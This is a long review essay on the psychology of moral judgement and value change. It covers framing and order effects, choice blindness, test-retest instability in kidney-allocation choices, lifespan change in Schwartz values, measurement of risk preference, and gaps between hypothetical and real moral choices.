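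The published studies probably overstate the effect. There were fewer small studies with weak results than expected, and a suspicious number of results fell right at the threshold of statistical significance. When McDonald and colleagues estimated what the missing studies would have shown, the effect fell to 0.22, which corresponds to a split of about 54% to 46%. About 85% of the comparisons also came from the disease problem or variations on it, so the average is weaker evidence about other moral questions.

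Philosophers respond to the disease problem much as other people do. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's follow-up, 79% of philosophers chose the risky programme when they read how many people would die, and 32% did when they read how many would be saved. Participants then saw a similar problem with the opposite wording, and their choices moved towards an even split. This counts against Mandel's suggestion that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", since the phrase should mean the same thing in both problems.

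Demaree-Cotton's survey mostly covered order effects. It left out the disease problem because that problem asks people to choose a programme rather than to judge one morally. Where there was an effect, the share of people making a given judgement differed between the two versions by 20 percentage points on average. Demaree-Cotton infers that about 80% of people would have made the same judgement with either version.

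McDonald and colleagues object to this inference. Suppose 30 of every 100 people move towards approval when the wording changes and 10 move away from it. The approval totals differ by 20, but the wording has affected 40 people. Comparing two groups therefore shows only the minimum number of people whose answers could have changed. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, make a similar argument for showing both versions to the same people. They tested four types of framing effect this way and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

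### Languages, smells and mealtimes

Psychologists have also claimed that moral judgements depend on circumstances irrelevant to the case, and the evidence for some of these claims is much stronger than for others.

The finding that people judge moral dilemmas differently in a foreign language has replicated fairly well. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa and colleagues, 2014) found that 18% of people would push the man off the footbridge when they read the case in their native language, but 44% would when they read it in a foreign one. About 80% would pull the lever in either language. A meta-analysis by Circi and colleagues (2021) also found an effect on moral choices, though a small one on average. One explanation is that using a foreign language weakens people's emotional reaction to pushing the man.

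The evidence that incidental disgust, meaning disgust at something unrelated to the case, affects moral judgements is weak. Early experiments suggested that people condemn wrongdoing more harshly when they smell something foul or sit at a dirty desk. Landy and Goodwin (2015) pooled 50 published and unpublished studies and found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, which disappeared when they allowed for publication bias. In 2020, a group of 11 laboratories repeated a well-known experiment in which a bitter drink had made people's judgements harsher, and found no clear effect. These results are a reason for caution about a report, cited by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, that the smell of a cleaning product shifted philosophers' moral judgements.

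The best-known evidence on hunger comes from Israeli parole hearings. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) found that judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a meal break. Critics pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order and prisoners without a lawyer tended to appear later in a session. Andreas Glöckner showed in 2016 that part of the pattern could arise if judges avoided starting a long case just before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. Hunger may still have some effect, but we cannot tell how much from these hearings.

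Much of the research on time of day concerns cheating rather than moral judgement. Kouchaki and Smith (2014) found that people cheated more in the afternoon than in the morning, but Gunia, Barnes and Sah (2014) found that early risers cheated more at night and night owls more in the morning.

### Defending an answer one never gave

Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg studied moral judgements by changing people's answers. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), they asked 160 volunteers in Sweden to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements. Some volunteers saw general principles, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. Others saw topical issues, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism.

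The questionnaire was on a clipboard, and the researchers had printed two of its statements on a slip of paper stuck over versions with the opposite meaning. When the volunteer turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the reversed statements. The ratings were unchanged, so someone who had agreed that the state should be allowed to read email now appeared to have agreed that it should not. The experimenter then asked the volunteer to read some of the statements aloud and explain the ratings.

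People show choice blindness when they fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. In one experiment, 69% of the volunteers missed at least one of two reversals of their views, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of a view they had stated a few minutes earlier.

The experiment shows that fluent reasons for a moral view are poor evidence that someone held it before being asked to explain it. The participants may still have had opinions. A person who sees an answer in her own handwriting has good reason to think she gave it, and may look for the reasons she must have had. Someone who rated a statement near the middle of the scale also has little to defend.

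In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether the change lasts. They altered people's answers about political issues, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, participants' opinions were still closer to the altered answers than they had been at first. The shift was considerably larger among people who had argued for the altered answer than among those who had only confirmed it. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 232 people. Some participants seem to have changed their opinions by arguing for the altered answers, though the questions were political rather than purely moral, and a week is a short time.

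### The same patients on different days

Moral judgements can also change when the wording, order and answer options stay the same. To measure how often this happens, researchers have to ask the same people the same question repeatedly.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, and judged 60 pairs in each. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid responses in at least three sessions.

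Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and switched the patients between left and right, so that people would be less likely to recognise the repeats. In the easier pairs, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In one such pair, one patient would gain five more years of life from the transplant but had two past convictions, weighed far more and had spent less time on the waiting list. In the hardest pairs, four features favoured each patient.

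The researchers scored a person's stability on each pair as the share of their answers that went to the patient they chose more often. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten scores 0.8. Scores range from 0.5, for an even split, to 1. Response instability, which is how often a person answers the same question differently when asked again, is 1 minus the stability score. It averaged between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair, and was lowest for the pairs in which seven features favoured one patient.

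These percentages are easy to misread. They give the share of answers that went to the patient someone chose less often, which is lower than the chance that two of her answers disagree. If each answer is an independent draw with probability p of being the less common one, two answers disagree when exactly one of them is:

- p = 0.06: 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.113, or about 11%
- p = 0.20: 2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.32, or 32%

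On that assumption, people asked twice about a pair at the top of the range would contradict themselves about a third of the time.

The assumption is doubtful, however. A person who remembers her earlier answer may repeat it, especially within a session. She may also change her mind once and keep the new view. If she chooses patient A eight times and then patient B twice, her instability is 20%, but she switches only once in nine opportunities. Instability may also vary between people. If 40% of participants answered at random and the rest always gave the same answer, average instability would again be 20%, but two answers from a randomly chosen participant would disagree only 20% of the time.

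Keswani and colleagues also looked for changes in how people decided. For each person and session, they fitted a statistical model that estimated how much weight the person gave to each feature. They then compared the predictions of each person's models for 10,000 random pairs of patients, correcting for chance agreement. The further apart two sessions were, the less their predictions tended to agree. The correlation was only −0.12, but it suggests that error does not explain all of the disagreement. A model based on 60 answers is imprecise, so two sessions would differ somewhat even if nobody had changed, but imprecision alone would not make the difference grow with time.

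People's answers were less stable when they found a pair difficult, relied on more features, or took longer to answer. The researchers take this as evidence that instability is not just random noise, but the result for difficulty does not establish this, because random errors would also affect close decisions most. A person who always gives each feature the same weight might feel strongly about one pair and be almost indifferent about another, and a momentary lapse is much more likely to reverse the second answer.

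Participants with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, perhaps because they had worked out what they thought, or because they were tired and wanted to finish. Of the 404 participants, 153 were below the median both for the stability of their answers and for the stability of the models fitted to those answers, and the weights they gave to the features kept shifting between sessions. Keswani and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's answers and used it to predict that person's other answers. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable in both respects. Predictions for the less stable group based on one session also usually got worse as more questions passed, which matters for anyone who wants a machine to learn a person's moral views.

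The choices were hypothetical, participants did not need medical training, and most of those who started the study did not complete three sessions. Few participants can have had an experience that would change their values over a couple of weeks. Even so, a single answer to a hard case poorly predicted what many of them would say a few days later.

### From framing to unreliability

Some philosophers think these findings undermine moral intuitions, the judgements people make without inferring them from anything else. Moral intuitionists hold that at least some of these judgements are justified without further support. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, a philosopher who also worked on the kidney study, argued against them in 2008. Here "reliable" has its philosophical meaning, on which a way of forming beliefs is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true. Demaree-Cotton sets out the argument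 in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified unless other beliefs support them.
2. Wherever framing affects people's moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing affects people's moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. We ought to know that it does.
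5. So in those circumstances, our moral intuitions are not justified unless other beliefs support them.

The second premise assumes that wording and order are morally irrelevant. If a person would call pulling the lever wrong under one description and permissible under another, one of her judgements must be mistaken, even if nobody can tell which.

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise for the sake of argument, but says that the second should take account of how often framing changes a judgement. Intuitions don't need to be perfectly reliable, since people are justified in believing most of what they see even though eyesight is fallible. The second premise should therefore say that intuitions are unreliable if framing is likely enough to determine them, and the third should say that framing is that likely to determine them in many circumstances. Sinnott-Armstrong gives 45% as an example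 of a chance of error that is too high. If framing determines a judgement only about 20% of the time, the revised third premise lacks support.

The 20% figure may also exaggerate the problem for everyday morality. Experimenters tend to pick strange cases on which people have no firm view, and even among these, order hardly affects judgements about the footbridge case. Demaree-Cotton expects framing to have little or no influence on beliefs such as "it is wrong to torture a child".

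Some of the largest effects in the survey may not be framing effects. In one case, a traveller can save a group of captives by shooting one of them. When the traveller was "you", 19% of laypeople thought shooting was obligatory, compared with 53% when the traveller was "Jim". Among philosophers, the figures were 36% and 9%. Demaree-Cotton argues that the change of person could be morally relevant, because readers know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

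The reply has gaps. If the comparison between groups gives only a minimum, framing may determine more than 20% of judgements. Outside the laboratory, several influences may also act on a judgement at once. If three influences each had an independent 20% chance of determining it, the chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Demaree-Cotton acknowledges this possibility but says nobody has tested how such influences combine. The data would also look the same if framing always determined the judgements of one person in five and never affected anyone else.

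Another problem with treating 80% as a measure of reliability is that a judgement can stay the same under both descriptions and be wrong both times. If framing determines 20% of judgements, and each of those is wrong under one of the two descriptions, framing guarantees an average error rate of 10%. We can't infer from this how many of the other 80% are wrong. The experiments therefore don't establish whether moral intuitions are reliable, though Demaree-Cotton can still say that Sinnott-Armstrong has not shown them to be unreliable.

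*Reliable but not home free?* (2016) argues that framing can change how strongly people hold an intuition even when it doesn't change the intuition itself. This creates a different difficulty whenever a philosopher settles a conflict between two intuitions by giving up the weaker one.

McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, accept that experiments cannot settle how much unreliability is too much. A small chance of error may be acceptable in a seminar on trolley problems but not in a decision about a patient's treatment. They conclude that people need to support their moral judgements with reasons, not that such judgements are never justified. Choice blindness makes this harder, because people can give convincing reasons for a view they did not hold. A reason is a better check on a judgement if the person accepted the reason before knowing which answer it would support.

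## How do values change over a lifetime, and what experiences change them?

Someone who gives the kidney to one patient on Tuesday and to the other on Thursday has probably not changed her values in two days, but she might change them over thirty years. To find out, researchers have to question the same people years apart and separate lasting change from the errors and passing influences that affect any single answer.

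### Ten values in a circle

Most of this research uses Schwartz's ten basic values. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, where neighboring values are easy to pursue together and opposite values tend to conflict. Nine of the ten fall into four groups, which form two opposed pairs.

| Group | Values | Opposed group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction (thinking and acting independently), stimulation (novelty and excitement) | Conservation |
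| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Self-transcendence |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence (care for people one knows), universalism (concern for all people and for nature) | Self-enhancement |

The tenth value, hedonism, lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Ruth's concern for animals belongs to universalism. If she took a job running a slaughterhouse for the authority, she would be pursuing power at the expense of universalism. Studies in almost 100 countries support the model, according to *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues, 2025).

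A typical values questionnaire describes several people, such as someone who likes to impress others with their success, and asks how much the respondent resembles each one. Some respondents say they resemble almost all of them. Researchers therefore usually subtract a respondent's average rating from each of their ratings. The adjusted scores show how important each value is relative to the respondent's other values, so they cannot all rise at once.

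### Growing up

Jin (2010), in *Stability and change in values*, combined longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Rank-order stability, or how well people keep their positions relative to one another, increased with age and peaked late in emerging adulthood, the period between adolescence and settled adult life. The average importance of values also changed most in emerging adulthood. Jin found values more stable than personality traits, whereas *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* found them slightly less stable over three years. In both, the rank-order stability of values was similar to that of traits like extraversion.

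Teenagers' rankings relative to their peers on each value change more. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, surveyed 465 high-school students four times between 15 and 18, using a later version of Schwartz's model that divides the ten values into 19. Over three years, rank-order correlations ranged from .30 for freedom to choose one's own actions to .56 for obeying rules.

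Measurement error partly explains why these figures are below 1. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, cite earlier studies in which retest correlations averaged .75 after six weeks and .56 after one to two years. If nobody's values changed within six weeks, .75 is the reliability of the questionnaire, and correcting for error raises the longer-term correlation to about .75. The same correction would raise the teenagers' range to between .40 and .75. The calculation is rough because these studies used different questionnaires, but error alone is unlikely to explain the lower figures.

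Vecchione and colleagues also correlated each student's whole set of value ratings with the same student's later set. The correlations averaged .66, but part of that similarity arises because teenagers tend to rank values in much the same order. When the researchers removed this shared pattern, the average fell to .45. Over the three years, having power over others and protecting nature became more important relative to other values, while benevolence, stimulation and hedonism became less important.

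Some children's values change more than others'. In *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) suspected that children with conflicting values would change most. They studied 7,126 children and adolescents across 13 samples. For each sample, they mapped the ten values in two dimensions and looked for the point that best fit each child's ratings, close to the values the child rated important and far from the unimportant ones. A child who rates obedience and independence equally highly is hard to place, because those values are on opposite sides of the map. The researchers measured incoherence by how poorly the best point fit the child's ratings.

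Children with less coherent values later changed their values more. The average correlation between incoherence and later change ranged from .15 to .40, depending on how the researchers measured each. Daniel and colleagues suggest that conflicting values may create a tension that children try to resolve, or that children may gradually absorb a more coherent set of values from the people around them, but they did not test either explanation.

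Careless answering could produce the same correlation. A child who ticks boxes at random will give incoherent ratings the first time and different ones the second, without any change in her values. The correlations were somewhat lower when the researchers estimated a trend over three or more sittings than when they compared the first two, as one would expect if noise explained part of the result. However, the two analyses did not cover the same samples.

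### Ageing, generation and history

Researchers once widely assumed that values settle in early adulthood, a view known as the formative years hypothesis. On this view, a society's values change mainly because people with new values replace people with old ones. A 60-year-old and a 20-year-old would differ because they grew up in different times, and the younger one would not come to resemble the older with age.

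Gvirtz and colleagues analysed the answers of 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 (average age 27.5) to an online *TIME* magazine quiz about which Star Wars character they most resembled. Older people put more weight on security, conformity and tradition, and less on achievement and pleasure. The differences were modest. The ten values measured together accounted for about 10% of the variation in age, and the 20 separate questions for about 12%. Using answers to the 20 questions, a statistical model correctly identified the older of two people about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For people more than 35 years apart, the figure was about 81%.

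This study is cross-sectional, meaning that it compared people of different ages instead of following the same people as they aged. If the average 60-year-old in 2020 rates tradition one point higher than the average 20-year-old, people may gain a point over forty years, or people born around 1960 may always have rated tradition a point higher than people born around 2000 ever will. Both explanations predict the same answers in 2020, so a larger sample would not help to choose between them. Gvirtz and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that people who came of age in the 1980s may have learned to value achievement then.

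Following people over time helps, but does not fully solve the problem, because everyone who ages ten years also lives through ten years of history. Suppose a person's score depends on her age, her birth year and the current year:

score = a × age + b × birth year + c × current year

Suppose we predict a person's score on a values survey by adding *a* times her age, *b* times her birth year and *c* times the current year. Her age plus her birth year equals the current year, to within a year, so adding any number to *a* and *b* and subtracting it from *c* leaves every predicted score the same. We can't determine which set of numbers is right from data alone, however much we collect. Researchers have to add an assumption, for example that recent history affected values only through unemployment and economic growth.

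Longitudinal data can still show that a cross-sectional comparison is misleading. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley followed adults in New Zealand from 2009 to 2012. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, they found that older people rated conservation values higher than younger people did, but that individuals on average rated them lower as the study went on. The first result fits the saying that people grow more conservative with age, but the second doesn't, unless events in those three years pushed everyone the other way.

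Smallenbroek and Stanciu analyzed answers spanning 11 years from 10,860 Dutch adults aged 25 to 70. On average, universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year relative to other values, while stimulation and achievement each fell by 0.015. Over a decade, the rise in universalism would move someone from the 50th percentile of the original distribution to about the 58th. Benevolence and conformity rose among younger adults and fell among older ones, so their averages barely changed.

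About half of the variation in the Dutch scores came from differences between people, and the other half from differences between one person's answers in different years. The second half includes random error and passing influences as well as any change in values. Differences in how fast people's scores steadily rose or fell explained only about 2% of the variation.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) analysed the same panel but kept only the 1,599 people who had answered every time. Both teams found similar changes within people for most values. But Leijen and colleagues attributed most of the differences between age groups to generation, while Smallenbroek and Stanciu attributed most of them to age. The teams' different statistical models appear to explain this disagreement, as expected from the algebra.

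The evidence is clearer that values keep changing after age 25. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, by Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, used two German panels covering 18 and 26 years and also found that values continue to develop in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth.

### The trouble with measuring an appetite for risk

Research on willingness to take risks suggests that watching what people do does not give firmer evidence than asking them to describe themselves, as questionnaires about values do. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, brought together 358 measures and 579,114 respondents. The measures included questions about how willing people were to take risks, questions about how often they did risky things like drinking or smoking, and behavioural tasks, such as choosing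 between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon that might burst.

The researchers estimated reliability from how retest correlations change over time. Random error lowers the correlation even if the second test comes the next day, while real change lowers it further as the years pass. Reliability averaged .61 for self-described willingness and .60 for reported frequency, but only .25 for behavioural tasks. Among the frequency measures, it ranged from .91 for smoking to .18 for unethical behaviour.

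To see what a reliability of .25 does, imagine a trait that never changes. People's true scores have a variance of 1, and the errors on each test have a variance of 3. The observed scores then have a variance of 4, of which a quarter is real. When the same people take the test again, their true scores are identical but their errors are new, so:

retest correlation = 1 / (1 + 3) = .25

People's appetite for risk does not change at all in this example, so the low correlation is not evidence that it is constantly changing.

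Unreliability also limits how well two measures can agree. If self-described willingness and a behavioural task measured exactly the same trait, they would still correlate at only about √(.61 × .25) = .39. Bagaïni and colleagues found that different measures agreed poorly, and they doubt that all of them measure the same thing. Their doubt seems reasonable, because a motorcyclist with a careful pension plan could honestly report being willing to take risks and still choose cautiously in the behavioural tasks, which mostly concern money.

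Low reliability affects averages much less than individual scores. If a thousand people play a lottery game before and after an earthquake, most of their individual errors cancel out, so a shift in the group's average may be real. The game would still not reliably show which people had changed.

### Major life events

People often say that an experience such as having a child, emigrating or living through a war changed what matters to them. *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (Pop and David, 2026) combined 35 studies that measured values before and after an event or, in some cases, simply at two times. The average change was about a third of a standard deviation, but results varied so much between studies that the average means little.

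For each group of values, the table compares the average change across all the studies with the change in studies where time passed but nothing in particular happened. The figures are in standard deviations.

| Group of values | All events | Passing of time alone |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| Conservation | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Openness to change | 0.30 | 0.36 |

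People seem to have changed about as much without a major event as with one. The comparison is crude because the studies covered different people and periods, but it is hard to attribute a change to an event when the change might have happened anyway. Pop and David make a similar point.

Opposed groups of values all appear to rise in the table, most likely because the analysis recorded the size of each change and ignored its direction. If so, random fluctuations would also count as change and would never cancel out. The largest figure, a rise of 0.94 in conservation values after war or terrorism, is based on only three samples, and its published standard error is an obvious misprint. It's plausible that people value security more after an attack, but this figure is weak evidence for this.

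Even a clear difference in values after a life event may have existed before it. Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues (2014) studied police recruits, students of business and psychology, and Polish migrants to Britain. In every group, people's values suited their new life early in the transition, which suggests that they had chosen it partly because of those values. The migrants, whose lives had changed most, showed the clearest signs that the new setting had changed their values.

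Someone who rates security higher after a burglary may have changed only her beliefs about how dangerous her street is, not her values. Most of these studies cannot distinguish between the two.

### A lifetime of stock returns

Economists have a better chance of separating beliefs from preferences when they study money, because they can ask people what returns they expect. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel tested whether Americans who had lived through poor stock markets took fewer financial risks. They summarised each person's experience as a weighted average of the returns in every year since birth:

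A = Σ w(k) × R(k)

w(k) = (age − k)^λ / Σ (age − j)^λ

Here R(k) is the stock market's return k years ago, and both sums run from last year back to the first year of the person's life. Dividing by the second sum makes the weights add up to 1. If λ is 0, every year counts equally. If λ is positive, recent years count for more, and if it is negative, childhood counts for more. Malmendier and Nagel estimated λ by finding the value that best explained people's investments.

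Suppose the market returned 10% every year until five years ago and nothing since. With λ = 1, last year has a weight of 30 for a 31-year-old, the year before has 29, and so on down to 1.

- **Aged 31:** The last five years carry 30 + 29 + 28 + 27 + 26 = 140 of a total weight of 465, or 30%. Her experienced return is 10% × 0.70 = 7.0%.
- **Aged 61:** The last five years carry 60 + 59 + 58 + 57 + 56 = 290 of a total weight of 1,830, or 16%. Her experienced return is 10% × 0.84 = 8.4%.

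The same slump therefore affects the younger person almost twice as much. Malmendier and Nagel's estimates of λ were generally above 1, so recent years counted for even more than in this example.

People who had experienced lower market returns were less likely to own stocks, put less of their money into them if they did, and said they were less willing to take financial risks. These results held after the researchers controlled for age and survey year. The researchers could separate these effects because a market crash changes young and old people's average experienced returns by different amounts, so experience does not simply track age or generation.

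Much of this may be a change in beliefs. People who had experienced poor stock market returns also expected lower returns in future, and people who had lived through low bond returns were less likely to own bonds. If people had simply become more cautious, their choices should not depend so closely on which investment had done badly. The lower willingness to take risks looks more like a change in preferences, but someone who expects little reward from risky investments might also describe herself as unwilling to make them. Whether beliefs or preferences change more, people seem to give the years they have lived through more weight than over a century of records would justify.

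### Violence and disaster

Studies conflict on whether people become more or less willing to take risks after losing a home or a relative, even though such a loss is a far more intense experience than watching a share index fall.

Voors and colleagues (2012) found that people in Burundi who had been more exposed to civil-war violence took more risks in experimental games. In Kenya, violence after the 2007 election interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, and Jakiela and Ozier (2019) found that those interviewed after the violence were much more averse to risk than those interviewed before it. Callen and colleagues (2014) found that Afghans exposed to violence preferred certainty more strongly when the researchers first asked them to recall a frightening experience. This result looks partly like a context effect, since it depended on what people had just been thinking about.

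Findings on natural disasters conflict in the same way. In Indonesia, Cameron and Shah (2015) found that people who had recently suffered a flood or earthquake chose safer options. In Japan, Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2018) compared the same people before and after the 2011 earthquake. Men, but not women, became more tolerant of risk and gambled more where the shaking was stronger, and these men were still more tolerant of risk five years later.

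The Indonesian result may reflect people's beliefs about future disasters. Villagers who had been through a disaster greatly overestimated the chance of another in the coming year. A family that expects its house to flood again may sensibly avoid taking on more risk in a game played for money. The Japanese result is harder to explain this way, although disasters also change people's wealth, health and the help they can expect from others.

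Different methods probably explain some of the disagreement between these studies. Several of them compare people who suffered more with people who suffered less, and the two groups may have differed beforehand. People who stay in a damaged village may also have always been less bothered by danger. Measures of risk preference agree so poorly that two studies could also reach opposite conclusions because one asked about hypothetical lotteries and the other used a different measure.

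Results for cooperation are more consistent. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer et al., 2016) reviewed studies from several countries and found that people more exposed to wartime violence tended to join more community groups and behave more cooperatively, especially towards members of their own group. This may be because they came to care more about their neighbours, or because they learned how much they could need their neighbours' help.

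### Coming to like what one has chosen

People's own choices also change their preferences. Jack Brehm (1956) asked women to rate household products, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and then to choose one of two as a gift. When they rated the products again, they rated the one they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower. The usual explanation came from Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that turning down something good is uncomfortable and that people reduce the discomfort by deciding it wasn't so good after all.

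Psychologists repeated this experiment for half a century before Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that its design was flawed. Ratings contain error, and a choice partly reflects what the person liked all along. Suppose Ruth's real liking is 6 for one poster and 4 for another, but she happens to rate both 5 the first time. Given a choice between them, she will probably take the one she prefers. If the errors in her second ratings average out to zero, she will then rate the posters 6 and 4 on average. She seems to like the chosen poster a point more and the rejected one a point less, although her preferences never changed.

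Choices tend to follow real preferences, so the errors do not cancel out across people. Someone who likes both posters equally will show no spread on average, but someone with a hidden preference will show a positive one, so the group average is above zero even if choosing has no effect. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people choose only after they had rated the options twice. The ratings still spread apart in favour of the option people later chose, although the choice could not have affected them.

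Later experiments avoided the problem, for instance by subtracting the spread in ratings that appears when people choose only after both ratings. Others used choices that couldn't reveal existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010) told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, when the screen had shown none. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the places they believed they had picked. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 experiments free of the original flaw and found an average effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Chen and Risen were right about the classic test, but the effect it was meant to show appears to be real.

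The blind choices also suggest that discomfort is at most part of the explanation, since people had little reason to regret a destination they never saw. They may instead have treated their supposed choice as evidence about their own taste. The volunteers who argued for moral views they had never held may have done something similar.

Researchers agree less about how long the effect lasts. The students who chose between job offers mostly returned to their earlier ratings within a week. But Sharot and colleagues (2012) found that choices between holiday destinations still affected people's ratings two and a half to three years later, though only if they had made the choices themselves. Both studies measured preferences for particular things, and no one has shown that picking a beach over a city changes how much a person values stimulation.

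### Predicting one's own change

People may underestimate how much they will change. In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson questioned more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and tastes. Some described how they had been ten years earlier, while others predicted how they would be in ten years. The researchers then compared, for example, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted with the changes that 40-year-olds remembered. At every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted. The pattern held for personality, Schwartz's ten values, and tastes such as favourite foods.

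People said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

One possible flaw is that people exaggerate how much they have changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked their results against a large American survey that had tested people's personalities twice, about ten years apart, and found that remembered change was close to measured change. The check did not cover values, and the match may be misleading even for personality. Two tests taken years apart will differ through random error even if the person is the same, so the survey could have overstated real change, and people could have overstated it by a similar amount when they looked back.

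A further objection is that people may expect to change without knowing how. Suppose Ruth expects tradition to matter to her either one point more or one point less in ten years, but has no idea which. If she has to give a single rating, her best forecast is today's rating, so her predicted change is zero even though her actual change will be one point. When she looks back in ten years, she will know which way she changed. Researchers who compared the ratings would find an illusion, although she predicted her future as well as anyone could. The objection is weaker when researchers ask people directly how much they expect to change.

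People underestimate some kinds of change but not others. Lachman and colleagues (2008) found that younger Americans overestimated how satisfied they would be with their lives nine years later. People may find it easier to imagine that their circumstances will improve than that they will want different things.

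## Do people do what they say they would do?

People might know what they would do tomorrow even if they cannot foresee what they will want in ten years. Much research on moral judgement relies on people knowing what they would do, because experimenters cannot put lives at risk to recreate cases like the trolley problem. Instead, participants read about a case and report what they would do, or what they think is right. A few research teams have presented the same choice both hypothetically and for real.

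People's predictions about their own conduct can be accurate for a group but wrong for many of its members. Suppose ten people say whether they would return a lost wallet, and each of them later finds one. If seven say they would return it and seven do, the predictions were accurate for the group. But the three who said they would keep the wallet may have returned it, while three of those who said they would return it kept it, in which case six of the ten predicted wrongly. The predictions also don't show whether people think keeping a wallet is wrong, since someone may condemn it and correctly predict that she will do it anyway.

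### Paying to spare someone pain

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave volunteers in Cambridge a £20 note and let them spend it on sparing another person electric shocks. In each of 20 rounds, paying £1 cancelled the shock, paying less made it milder, and paying nothing meant the strongest shock. At the end, the volunteers could multiply what they had left by a random number up to ten, so someone who kept all £20 might leave with £200.

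Each volunteer met the other person beforehand and felt a mild sample shock. After every choice, the volunteer watched a video of the other person's hand reacting. In fact the other person was working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings of real shocks from an earlier session.

The 20 volunteers kept £12.52 on average, and every one of them kept something. Another 26 people, who read a short description and imagined taking part, said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% predicted the opposite, that participants would keep less when the money and shocks were real.

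The two averages are not quite comparable. The volunteers made 20 choices on a sliding scale, whereas the others answered one written question about whether they would spend the money to stop the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread for the imagined version match those of a group in which 24 people said they would spend all £20 and two said they would keep it all. Someone who would have compromised at 50p a round probably had no way to say so. The groups were also small, and the researchers had recruited the volunteers for a study of economic decisions but told the others to imagine a psychology experiment. These differences may have widened the gap, but they seem unlikely to explain all £11 of it.

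Some volunteers may also have suspected that the shocks were fake. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who expressed serious doubts. Of the remaining 20, the 15 who were most convinced that the shocks were real kept an average of £11.75, which implies an average of nearly £15 for the other five. Disbelief may therefore have raised the overall average a little, but even the most convinced volunteers kept more than half the money on average.

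In a second study, the researchers made the imagined version more and more like the real one. One group read a longer description, another worked through the 20 rounds on a computer, and a third also met the other person and felt the sample shock. The amount people kept rose with each step. The third group kept about as much imaginary money as the original volunteers had kept in real money.

FeldmanHall and colleagues conclude that people given a thin description fall back on the rule against harming others because they struggle to imagine how tempting the money would be. But the computer versions also replaced one question with 20 small choices, so the new format may explain some of the change. Either way, the third group knew that they would receive no money and that nobody would feel a shock, so the difference between real and imaginary stakes can't easily explain the original gap on its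 own.

### Harming one to spare five

The Cambridge volunteers had a selfish reason to break a moral rule, but the person choosing in a sacrificial dilemma usually gains nothing either way. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) built such a dilemma in a laboratory at Ghent University.

A student entered a room and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and the other with a single mouse. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The researchers expected most students to know of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, so they said that this was not a test of obedience and that students could leave at any time. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards.

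Of the 192 students who faced the cages, 16% did nothing to help the five mice. Of 83 others who only read about the cages, 34% said they would do nothing.

This result is hard to explain with the influential dual-process theory. According to that theory, people decide to harm one and save several by weighing costs and benefits, and refuse because they react emotionally to doing harm. A live mouse should provoke more emotion than a described one, so the theory seems to predict more refusals in the laboratory. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that students misjudged what they would do because they had never faced such a choice, or that people care more about looking virtuous when they answer hypothetical questions.

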